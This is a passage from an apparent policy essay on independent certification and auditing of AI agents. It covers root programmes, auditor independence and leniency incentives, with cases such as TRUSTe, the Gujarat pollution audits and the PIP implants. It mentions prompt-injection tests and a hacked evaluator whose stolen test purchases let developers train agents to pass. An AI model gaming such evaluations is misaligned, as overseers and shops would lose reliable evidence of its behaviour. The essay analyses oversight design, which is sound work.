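| State-licensed verification organisations | Resemble auditors, with whatever access the law adds | Want to keep both clients and their licence | The state that licenses them |
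| Insurers | Know about past losses, which are still few for agents | Pay when an insured agent causes harm | Insurance regulators and policyholders |

AI developers already test their own models and publish many of the results. A developer can confirm which model produced a reply, but it is a much less convincing judge of whether that model is safe. It also didn't choose Northgate's instructions or tools. Developers would also be a poor choice to run root programmes, because each could reject the certifiers its competitors use.

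Payment networks have a better claim to be the root programme for purchases. In 2025 Visa published its Trusted Agent Protocol, under which approved agents sign their requests so that shops can recognise them. That year Mastercard also introduced Agent Pay, which registers agents before they can pay. Both deal mainly with identity and permission.

The card industry also has experience choosing assessors. In 2006 five card brands founded the PCI Security Standards Council, which sets rules for protecting card data. The council trains and lists the assessors who check large merchants' compliance, and can remove them from the list. The card networks enforce the rules through their contracts. A similar list of evaluators for purchasing agents seems feasible. But a network finds out about misconduct mostly when somebody disputes a payment. If Northgate's agent told a competitor what a customer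 planned to buy, Visa would see nothing unusual.

Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States, test leading models but don't issue certificates for agents. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposed framework that would make a CAISI evaluation mandatory before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed a deadline the developer could go ahead, so the requirement's effect would depend on CAISI having enough staff to finish evaluations on time. The paper adds that, with roughly five frontier laboratories, government testing might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

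That argument is strong for five laboratories, but it doesn't extend to thousands of companies like Northgate, each of which may change its agent every week. A government could more realistically test the underlying models and supervise the private bodies that test everything else.

Accredited auditors already offer a service Northgate could buy. Desai (November 2026), in *Schellman CEO*, described a joint offering from AICPA, the American accountants' association, and AIUC, the AI Underwriting Company. It combines a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant reports on a company's controls, such as those for security, with AIUC-1 certification, which includes technical tests of the agent that the assessors repeat every quarter. The combination makes sense because accountants know how to check records but may know little about prompt injection, and many people who can attack a model have never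 examined a company's controls.

Insurers have a motive that the others lack, since they pay when an insured agent causes a loss. AIUC combines its standard with insurance for this reason. But an insurer needs past claims to set a price, and agents have produced few. If the same trick works on every copy of a model, the claims will also arrive together, which insurers especially dislike. An insurer can respond by raising the premium or excluding AI from the policy, but neither makes the agent safer. It also has no financial reason to worry about harm beyond the policy's limit.

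### Licensing private verifiers

A state could decide which certifiers count, as a root programme does, by licensing private verifiers and letting AI companies choose among them. Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed a version of this in 2019, which they called "regulatory markets". In their scheme, the government decides what outcomes it wants, private regulators compete to achieve them efficiently, and the government withdraws the licence of any that fail.

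Supporters expect competition to produce better testing methods than a government office would, while critics expect it to produce lenient verifiers because AI companies choose who verifies them. Much depends on whether the state can distinguish rigorous verifiers from lenient ones. If serious failures are rare, a lenient verifier's clients may have a clean record for years. To detect the leniency, the state would have to repeat some of the verifiers' work, which would require much of the expertise it hoped to leave to the private sector.

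California has been the main testing ground for the idea. Senator Jerry McNerney's bill SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed that the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI systems. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes the approach, calls such bodies independent verification organisations. The original bill would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. This defence would give developers a strong reason to take part, but it would also make mistakes more serious, since an injured person might lose a claim because a verifier had been careless.

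California's main law on frontier AI, SB 53, has since January 2026 required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and disclose how far they use outside evaluators. An earlier draft would also have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that clause. In an April 2026 conversation on *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed the weaknesses of SB 53 and of New York's comparable RAISE Act, along with the case for independent auditors.

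### Auditing the auditors

Miles Brundage, formerly a senior policy researcher at OpenAI, runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reported its launch in January. Brundage describes it in *The Launch of AVERI* as a think tank trying to make outside auditing of frontier AI effective and universal. According to The Decoder, AVERI raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies.

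The main proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), recommends that independent experts examine AI companies using non-public information. They would look at the whole company, including its security, internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions, because a test of one model can miss risks that arise elsewhere.

Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels for how much an audit can establish. At the first level, the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, they see more confidential material and assess the company more broadly. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level, so even the best audit available today depends on a fair amount of honesty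 from the company.

Access to models is a large part of the difficulty. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) discusses a joint report by AVERI, Google and others on how evaluators choose between testing a model through the company's online service, which can expose the test questions to the developer, and obtaining the weights, which exposes the model to the evaluator. MINT Research also relays a proposed rule that "auditees can pay but not select", which would stop a developer from choosing the most lenient auditor.

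Brundage and colleagues recommend creating a non-profit body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB oversees the auditors of companies listed on American stock markets, and Congress created it after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The AI version would set standards, accredit auditors and inspect their work. It could inspect an audit by having a second auditor repeat the work with the same access, then comparing their conclusions. It could also fine auditors or revoke their accreditation. The government would have final approval of the body's standards.

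This is the most complete current proposal for a root programme. The programme would have a firmer legal basis than Google's and could pay better salaries than a government agency. Brundage and colleagues also want it to have varied sources of funding and to be acceptable in several countries, so that no single government captures it. But it requires legislation. Until that passes, they would rely on pressure from customers, investors and insurers, and on public reports about the quality of audits.

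The paper also favours a large and varied pool of auditors, to avoid depending on a few firms. This is in tension with the weakest-link argument, because each new auditor gives developers another chance to find a lenient one. Published assurance levels and repeat audits would help readers tell careful auditors from careless ones, but only if readers look beyond the word "audited". Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test, certify or insure AI systems, including AIUC and UL Solutions, and these organisations could gain business if auditing became standard.

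The plan is also about companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A good audit of the company that made Northgate's model would show the shop that the developer has sound procedures, but not that Northgate gave the agent sensible instructions, so a separate certifier would still have to examine the agent.

### The White House accord

The main American commitment to outside auditing is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. The accord commits each company to four layers of controls and audits, and webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of its text.

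The first layer is internal controls on what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including controls that stop them from hacking other systems. In the second, an internal team checks that these controls work. In the third, an "independent external auditor or evaluator" separately assesses whether they work. The fourth is an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

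*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) points out that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and its text says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

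The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, agreed to some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that each company would form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026. The companies also committed to minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have a board committee review compliance by then. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no binding deadline for finishing their work.

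A company can therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with any auditor it chooses. Desai's main criticism is that the accord doesn't specify who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise through assessments of very different quality. An assessor might have helped design the controls it is judging, or might agree to leave the most serious risks out of scope.

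Desai is chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from a rule that only accredited firms qualify. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary also from the audit industry, argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both have an interest in the answer, but the gap is real. *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026), in the trade publication Human Resources Director, also notes that the pact names no auditors and isn't legally binding.

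Accreditation alone would not be enough. An accredited firm with no experience of attacking AI models could produce a neat but worthless report, missing a serious problem that a small, unaccredited research group might find. Rules on qualifications would have to cover skill in both auditing and attacking models, perhaps by requiring a lead auditor to bring in specialists and take responsibility for the whole result, as Brundage and colleagues suggest.

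Even a strict version of the accord would help Northgate's customers only indirectly. The outside auditor assesses a developer's controls and reports to its board. None of the four layers produces a certificate that a shop could check.

### The EU's AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, providers assess their own systems and declare that they comply for nearly all the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants or judging a consumer's credit. The provider of a biometric system, such as one that identifies people by their faces, may do the same if it has fully applied the relevant official standards. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a member state. AI that is part of a product such as a medical device also needs a notified body if the rules for that product require one.

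Providers can generally choose their notified body, so the risk of lenient assessors remains, although the member state can withdraw a body's designation. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

An agent that buys office equipment isn't on the high-risk list, so Northgate needs no assessment of this kind. If Northgate added a feature that decided which consumers could buy on credit, it would probably have to assess that feature, but could do so itself. A European shop that wants an outsider's opinion of the agent will have to request one, because the law doesn't require it.

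### Whether agents will have a gatekeeper

On the web, the browser stands between the user and every site, updates its list of CAs automatically and displays a warning when a certificate fails. Agents have no equivalent. An agent may deal with shops, public offices and other agents, each of which runs its own software and can choose its own trust anchors. No single company can therefore remove a corrupt certifier everywhere, but none can shut an honest one out of the whole market either.

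Few relying parties will want to choose certifiers themselves, which weakens this argument. The owner of a small online shop will use whatever list comes with the shop's sales software or fraud filter rather than compare evaluators' methods. The supplier of that list will be in much the same position as Google. Large suppliers already exist. Cloudflare, for example, protects a substantial share of the world's websites from unwanted automated traffic and has begun to recognise agents that sign their requests.

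Large marketplaces can also set terms for their own sites. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over an agent that shopped on Amazon for its users. Amazon objected that the agent did not identify itself, while Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying a competitor. Both complaints are plausible, since a marketplace has good reason to want to know when software is using a customer's account, and Amazon has its own shopping assistants.

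For purchases, a few powerful gatekeepers seem likely. They will be weaker than browser makers in one respect. A website can't reach Chrome's users without going through Chrome, but an agent that operates a customer's own browser can look like the customer and skip the certificate check. Outside commerce, it is harder to see who could be the gatekeeper, because a hospital, a tax office and a private email account share no payment network. A certifier that one of them rejects may still serve the other two.

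A platform that became the gatekeeper would need tighter rules than Google's root programme has. Google competes with some certificate authorities, but selling certificates is a small part of its business. A marketplace that sells its own shopping agent could gain a great deal by rejecting a rival's certifier. A gatekeeping platform should at least publish its criteria, give reasons for a refusal and let someone independent hear appeals, while keeping the power to suspend a certifier immediately in an emergency.

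Relying parties could also share evidence about certifiers but decide separately which ones to trust, as root programmes do with the Common CA Database. Each certifier would file its methods, audits and past mistakes in a shared database. A payment network, a hospital group and a supplier of shop software could then each list the certifiers it trusts for its own purposes. A small shop could follow the list of whichever organisation has the most to lose from the mistakes that would harm the shop.

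## Who pays the certifier, and what that does to the certificate

A shop that borrows a list of trusted certifiers still depends on how those certifiers earn their money. Northgate, which needs a good test result to sell its purchasing agent, would normally choose the evaluator, pay it and decide whether to rehire it the next year. The evaluator may call itself independent, a word the White House accord uses but doesn't define.

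A root programme could check independence by asking four questions, which contracts and invoices should answer:

1. Who selects the certifier?
2. Who pays it, and does the amount depend on the result?
3. Who decides what it may see?
4. Who can dismiss it or stop hiring it?

If Northgate both pays the certifier and controls its access to the agent, the certifier might still do honest work, but possibly against its own commercial interest. Funding and access can also be in different hands. Taxpayers fund Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, while AI developers decide how much of their models it sees. A certifier that also sells consulting to Northgate could lose that business as well as the certification fee.

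### Why a paid certifier might become lenient

The argument that payment by the subject leads to leniency has five premises:

1. Northgate can choose among several certifiers that shops accept.
2. Northgate wants a pass and will go elsewhere if it doesn't get one.
3. Northgate can find out which certifiers are lenient, for instance by asking other developers.
4. Shops can't find this out, because a careless certifier's certificate looks the same as a careful one's.
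5. A certifier expects to lose less from a wrong pass than from a lost client.

If all five hold, lenient certifiers win clients, and careful ones have to relax their standards or shrink. Nobody has to take a bribe.

People mostly disagree about the last premise. Suppose that refusing Northgate would cost the certifier F in future fees, and that a wrong pass would cost it D in damages and lost business if it came to light, which happens with probability q. Looking only at the money, leniency pays when

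F > q × D

With F at $50,000 and D at $2 million, leniency pays unless at least one wrong pass in 40 comes to light.

Defenders of private certification reply that D is usually enormous. One scandal can drive away all of a certifier's clients, and the people it misled may sue. This is a good reply where mistakes are easy to discover, but a leaked card number is hard to trace to one purchase by one agent. Even a proven leak doesn't show the certifier did anything wrong, because an agent can pass an honest test and leak later. Reputation and liability may therefore restrain a certifier of agents less than they restrain, say, a bridge inspector.

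### TRUSTe's privacy seals

TRUSTe sold seals that websites displayed to show that they met its privacy standards. The sites chose TRUSTe and paid it up to $7,999 a year. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether the seal was informative, using data on about half a million of the most popular websites. The data came from SiteAdvisor, whose software entered a new email address in each site's forms and counted the junk mail that followed. The software also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware. Edelman tested a rival seal, BBBOnLine's, in the same way.

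| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Edelman uses Bayes' rule to show what a useful seal would require. Let t mean that a site is trustworthy and s that it has the seal. Then

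P(t | s) = P(s | t) × P(t) / P(s)

TRUSTe's seal should make a visitor more confident in a site only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. In these data, 0.17 per cent of the trustworthy sites held the seal, compared with 0.38 per cent of the untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew this would have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

The result held when Edelman controlled for site popularity and type, and when the comparison covered only sites with downloads or email forms, which can fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways. The seal also seems to have become less informative over time. None of the 28 sites TRUSTe had certified by January 1998 was untrustworthy, but 3.4 per cent of the 1,554 on its list in January 2006 were. This trend is less certain, because Edelman judged the older members by their later conduct.

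There are two other reasons for caution. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and SiteAdvisor's tests differed from TRUSTe's rules. A site could send people hundreds of emails a week and still satisfy TRUSTe. But most visitors probably took the seal as a sign of general good conduct, so the mismatch was a problem for them.

The figures alone don't show that fees made TRUSTe lenient. Dubious sites may have been keener to buy a seal, since a famous and honest site gains little from one. Edelman calls this adverse selection. But dubious sites would apply only if they expected to pass, and TRUSTe gave them reason to. It relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments and had revoked only two certificates in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onward and concluded that none required a member to change anything. Its members included Direct Revenue, whose advertising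 software was often installed without the user's consent and could reinstall itself disguised as a printer driver.

TRUSTe rejected Edelman's conclusion when the study first circulated. In a blog post, TRUSTe (2006) called its process rigorous and reported that 12 per cent of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. This is some evidence that TRUSTe scrutinised applicants, but it doesn't show how closely TRUSTe monitored sites that had already paid and been certified.

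BBBOnLine's seal complicates the case against paid certifiers, because its applicants also paid, up to $7,000 a year. Its members were more trustworthy than average, although with only three untrustworthy sites among them, the difference could be chance. Edelman reports that people in the industry credited the better results to BBBOnLine's detailed evaluation of applicants. So a certifier paid by those it certifies isn't necessarily lenient. BBBOnLine was stricter and probably better for visitors, but it lost the market. It had a backlog of applications, had issued only 631 certificates, and eventually closed the programme to new applicants.

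### The missed annual checks

TRUSTe also told the public that it rechecked every certified company each year. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that TRUSTe had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe replied that the missed checks were less than 10 per cent of the total, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn. TRUSTe had become a for-profit company in 2008 but let clients continue to describe it as a non-profit in their privacy policies. It settled without admitting wrongdoing.

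The final order, which the FTC (2015) approved the following March, bars TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process or its corporate status. TRUSTe also paid $200,000, or less than $200 for each missed check. Advocacy groups called the amount "far too low to deter future violations", according to MediaPost's *TRUSTe Finalizes Settlement With FTC*. The FTC answered that it was a significant portion of what clients had paid for the reviews TRUSTe never did.

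If the penalty is only a portion of the fees, a certifier can skip the work, get caught and still profit. Even the publicity took years to arrive. The FTC's order allows penalties of up to $16,000 for each future violation, which would be a much stronger deterrent if anyone were checking regularly.

Visitors who relied on a seal were also in a weak position. Edelman points out that TRUSTe's terms prohibited users from relying on its certifications and that BBBOnLine disclaimed liability for its listings. A shop should check an agent's certificate for similar terms, because a certifier that accepts no liability to the shop has removed much of D from the calculation.

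### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

A two-year experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat comes much closer to isolating the effect of payment than TRUSTe's record does, because researchers changed the auditors' incentives for a random half of the 473 industrial plants in the trial. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment.

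Gujarat required these plants to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. But the plant chose and paid the auditor. The average fee was about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

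For the randomly chosen half, the researchers made four changes:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant in the first year.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits backchecks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

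Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while backchecks at the same plants found that 59 per cent did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the backcheck readings. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

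The changes cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. This makes it unlikely that the reform simply attracted more honest auditors. It also counts against the theory, which Duflo and colleagues attribute to psychologists, that auditors deeply involved with their clients can't be impartial whatever the incentives.

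The plants responded by polluting less, and about six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. They had the most to fear, since the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations and could cut off a plant's water and electricity. Honest audits probably wouldn't have reduced pollution if nobody had acted on them.

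Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each change contributed, because they introduced the changes as a package. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay. Auditors who had recently experienced a backcheck also reported more accurately at plants still under the old rules. Neither comparison was randomised, but both suggest that auditors care whether someone repeats their work.

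If each report has a 20 per cent chance of being checked by a repeat visit, an auditor who falsifies ten has an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8^10) of having at least one checked. In the example with the $50,000 fee, honesty pays if exposure would cost the certifier more than $2 million. Raising q to 20 per cent would lower that threshold to $250,000.

Backchecks would be less conclusive for agents. A second evaluator would need the same version of Northgate's agent, which may last only a week. Finding rare failures is also partly a matter of luck. If the agent leaks in 1 purchase in 10,000, and two honest evaluators each run 10,000 independent purchases, there is a 47 per cent chance that one finds a leak and the other finds none, so a disagreement like this wouldn't prove misconduct. Backchecks would work best against an evaluator that had skipped its tests or overlooked frequent failures,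 which is roughly what the Gujarat auditors had done.

### Breast implants and the limits of paperwork

A certifier can also do what its contract requires and still miss the danger. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants around the world and filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. European law required a notified body to approve the company's quality system, and PIP chose and paid the German firm TÜV Rheinland to do this.

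TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never examined the company's business records or had the implants inspected. In March 2010, French regulators inspected the factory after reports of ruptured implants and discovered the fraud. A court later sent PIP's founder to prison, and the company went bankrupt, so many of the women who had received the implants sued the certifier instead.

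Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP breast implants, argued in the German courts that TÜV Rheinland would have discovered the wrong silicone if it had checked delivery notes and invoices. In 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies such as TÜV Rheinland had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not comply. It left compensation largely to national law, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected Schmitt's claim. French courts disagreed for years, until the Paris court of appeal found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. TÜV Rheinland has maintained that PIP deceived it too.

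Liability, which was supposed to make D large, therefore depends heavily on what the certifier had a duty to inspect. A firm that certifies Northgate's written policy on card data could escape liability for a leak if nobody had asked it to look at the agent's logs. The EU has since tightened its rules for medical devices, and notified bodies must now make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples of the product. The closest equivalent for an agent would be a surprise test of the version customers are using that day.

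### The dispute over Delve

A recent dispute concerns companies that prepare a client for an audit and also introduce the auditor. Delve, an American start-up, sells software that helps companies collect evidence for security and privacy audits such as SOC 2. In 2026 an anonymous author accused it of fraud. *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), an article in MIT's student newspaper The Tech, reports that the author was a former client who alleged that Delve had generated fake compliance reports and used auditors that were fronts for dubious foreign firms. It also reports that the start-up accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory. The business magazine Inc. reports that several clients announced they were moving to competitors.

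The allegations are unproven, and Delve denies them. Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* states that the company issues no audit reports, and that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and sign the results. It attributes the similarities between reports to standard templates. In a later statement, Delve described the posts as a mix of fabricated claims, selected screenshots and data taken out of context. Delve offered customers a free second audit by a different accredited firm, and promised to label its templates more clearly and let customers see its communications with auditors.

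By Delve's own account, customers could bring their own auditor or use one from its network. Even that arrangement raises a question about independence. An auditor in such a network may get much of its work through the platform, and the platform's operator wants customers to pass quickly. The auditor therefore has a reason to please a company that is neither client nor subject in the audit contract. A root programme that asks who selects a certifier should also ask about referrals. This would apply to any similar platform, however the dispute over Delve ends.

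### AIUC-1 and the insurer's interest

The AIUC-1 standard for agents brings several of these roles together. AIUC writes the standard and also offers insurance, while outside audit firms assess agents against it. In October 2026, AIUC and the AICPA announced a joint offering in which a licensed accountant signs the SOC 2 report. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the two organizations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents.

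The accountants' professional rules require some independence, for example by restricting financial ties to clients. But if Northgate bought the package, it would still choose and pay the assessor, provide the access and decide whether to renew. Because the AICPA is involved, the assessor could lose a professional licence. Gujarat's auditors could lose theirs too, so that risk probably isn't enough unless someone repeats the assessor's work.

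The quarterly technical tests are far better than an annual visit. For Northgate, they would mean new attempts to trick the agent into leaking data or placing bad orders. But if Northgate changed the agent every week, about a dozen versions could reach customers between tests. Quarterly tests by the same assessor also can't replace a backcheck, because a lenient assessor could be lenient in every test.

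Insurance changes the incentives more, because the insurer pays for some of the agent's mistakes. That partly aligns its interests as certifier with those of the people the agent might harm. The insurer may also detect carelessness through claims that a customer or regulator would never see.

The policy's limit makes this alignment only partial. Suppose a major leak would cost Northgate's customers $10 million in total and the policy pays at most $1 million. A better test would cost $50,000 a year and lower the annual chance of such a leak from 4 to 2 per cent. It would reduce customers' expected losses by $200,000 a year but the insurer's expected payouts by only $20,000. The insurer therefore has no financial reason to pay for the test, even though it is clearly worth doing. The insurer also has no financial reason to prevent losses that the policy excludes or that customers never discover.

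Combining the roles could also create new conflicts. A company that sells both certification and insurance earns more when more agents pass, and may accept some extra claims to gain more business. If it arranges the policies and another insurer carries the risk, it can earn its commission without paying for the losses. After an accident, the company might want to show that Northgate broke the standard so that it could refuse the insurance claim, but as the standard's author it would prefer to show that certified agents are safe. Insurance is therefore most convincing when the company that bears the losses can choose the evaluator but doesn't sell the certificate.

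### Access as a form of payment

Some evaluators charge no fees. METR, an American non-profit that tests what leading AI models can do, relies mainly on donations. It has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it accepts free access to their models and computing credits. Britain's AI Security Institute is publicly funded. Neither would lose revenue by publishing a bad result, which removes the most obvious pressure towards leniency.

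Both still depend on developers for access to their models. No British law obliges a company to let the institute test a model before release, so it works by voluntary agreement. It tested versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 this way in 2024, together with its American counterpart. An evaluator that publishes harsh findings might get less time with the next model or a more restricted version of it. This could make an evaluator cautious even if it takes no money from the developer.

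Better access can also give the developer more control over what the evaluator publishes. For its August 2025 report on GPT-5, METR could see the model's reasoning, and OpenAI answered a list of questions about how it had trained the model. To its credit, METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report because METR had received sensitive information. Readers got a better-informed evaluation, but they couldn't know what METR would have written without that condition.

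| Arrangement | Who selects? | Who pays? | Who decides access? | Who can end it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary certifier of Northgate's agent | Northgate | Northgate | Northgate | Northgate |
| Gujarat before the experiment | The plant | The plant | The plant, within state rules | The plant |
| Gujarat under the experiment | Researchers, at random | A central pool | State rules | Researchers and the regulator |
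| METR | METR and the developer | Mainly donors | The developer | Either side |
| UK AI Security Institute | The institute and the developer | Taxpayers | The developer | Either side |

An evaluator also depends on the developer's staff, who know where the problems are and can explain confusing results. This dependence can be delicate, as a dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

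The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

An outsider can't tell from these accounts whether the researchers broke a reasonable rule. A developer has to protect trade secrets and security information, so it can't let every employee tell an evaluator everything. But staff who don't know what they're allowed to share may say as little as possible. A contract could reduce this risk by naming the employees who may speak to the evaluator, listing the subjects they may discuss, and protecting them if they keep to those subjects. Otherwise, an evaluator could have full access to a model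 and still not hear from staff about the model's worst faults.

### Designs that the evidence supports

Random repeat tests have the strongest case for being introduced first, because they directly raise the chance that somebody discovers a false report and were part of the package that worked in Gujarat. If a repeat costs as much as the original test, checking one certificate in five adds about 20 per cent to the cost of testing. Northgate would also have to keep a copy of each tested version and let a second evaluator see it, which creates another way for its secrets to leak. Somebody independent has to choose which certificates to check, because certifiers would otherwise volunteer their best work.

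A root programme could assign Northgate an evaluator each year by drawing a name from a list of qualified firms. Northgate would then lose its power to reward leniency, but it might get an evaluator who knows little about purchasing agents, and it couldn't bargain over the price. Separate lists for different kinds of agent would help with expertise, but a list of only two firms would make the draw fairly predictable. Evaluators also need a way to challenge their removal from the list, or the root programme will have the same power over them that Northgate used to have.

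A central fund with fixed fees would complete the separation, but it would cost noticeably more. The Gujarat fee was nearly twice what plants had been paying, although much of the difference paid for measurements the auditors should have been taking anyway. If a payment network added a tenth of a cent to each purchase, it would collect $365,000 a year for testing from a popular agent that made a million purchases a day, but only $365 from one that made a thousand. The larger sum might pay for a serious testing programme. Popular agents would have to subsidise small ones, or small developers would need a cheaper and narrower test. Desai similarly warns that assurance too expensive for smaller firms would leave gaps in the market.

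Bonuses for accuracy make sense when a second measurement can settle who was right, as with claims about which tools an agent has or how often a common attack succeeds against it. For very rare failures, they would mostly reward luck, and evaluators might start reporting whatever they expect the others to report to protect their bonuses.

Making certifiers liable to the shops that rely on their certificates would give certifiers a reason to care about mistakes that repeat tests miss. TRUSTe's terms and the PIP judgments suggest that the certificate should state what the certifier had to inspect and forbid it to disclaim responsibility for that work. Certifiers would charge more and refuse some difficult cases, and small certifiers might not find insurance. A cap on damages would keep more of them in business, but one as low as TRUSTe's $200 per missed check would hardly change their behaviour.

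Where nobody can impose these arrangements, disclosure is an alternative that costs almost nothing. Desai recommends that assessors declare their commercial relationships before they start and that reports state what they left out. A certificate could also list the answers to the four questions about selection, payment, access and dismissal in a standard form that a shop's software can read. This helps only if the shop distinguishes between a certificate from an evaluator Northgate chose and one from an evaluator drawn by lot. Publishing failed tests would make it harder for Northgate to try one evaluator after another until it passed.

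## False certificates and compromised certifiers

Choosing evaluators at random and repeating their tests would remove much of the temptation to sign false certificates. But evaluators could still make mistakes or have their signing keys stolen.

### Four ways a certificate can go wrong

In the simplest case, a certifier issues a false certificate by mistake. The Turkish CA TurkTrust accidentally gave two customers certificates that let them act as CAs, and one of those certificates was later used to issue a false certificate for Google's sites, according to Unmitigated Risk's *Exploring Browser Distrust*. An evaluator could similarly attach October's test result to the November version of Northgate's agent. The evaluator's software might also miss leaked card numbers that the agent wrote with spaces between the digits.

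A certifier can break the rules and still issue a true certificate. In 2019 a software fault affected certificates from Apple, Google and GoDaddy. Their serial numbers contained 63 random bits instead of the required 64, but the certificates still named the right websites. Similarly, an evaluator might try only 20 of 40 required attacks on an agent that would have resisted all 40.

Root programmes object to such lapses because a CA that ignores small rules may also ignore important ones. This objection is even stronger for certificates about behaviour, because nobody can look up the right answer afterwards and most of the certificate's value comes from the procedure.

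A hacked certifier is more dangerous, because the intruder can sign anything, including a pass for an agent that nobody has tested. An intruder could also steal the test purchases and sell them to developers, who would train their agents to pass. The evaluator would then sign accurate results with its own key, but the certificates would mislead shops.

Finally, a certifier can be dishonest. The Chinese certificate authority WoSign backdated certificates to avoid a deadline for retiring an outdated algorithm, and browser makers stopped trusting it in 2016. An evaluator could similarly sign results for tests it never ran, perhaps to save money.

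A shop can't distinguish these cases, because the signature is valid in all of them. When Fina issued certificates for Cloudflare's 1.1.1.1 service without permission, even experts couldn't tell at first whether it was a mistake or an attack.

### DigiNotar

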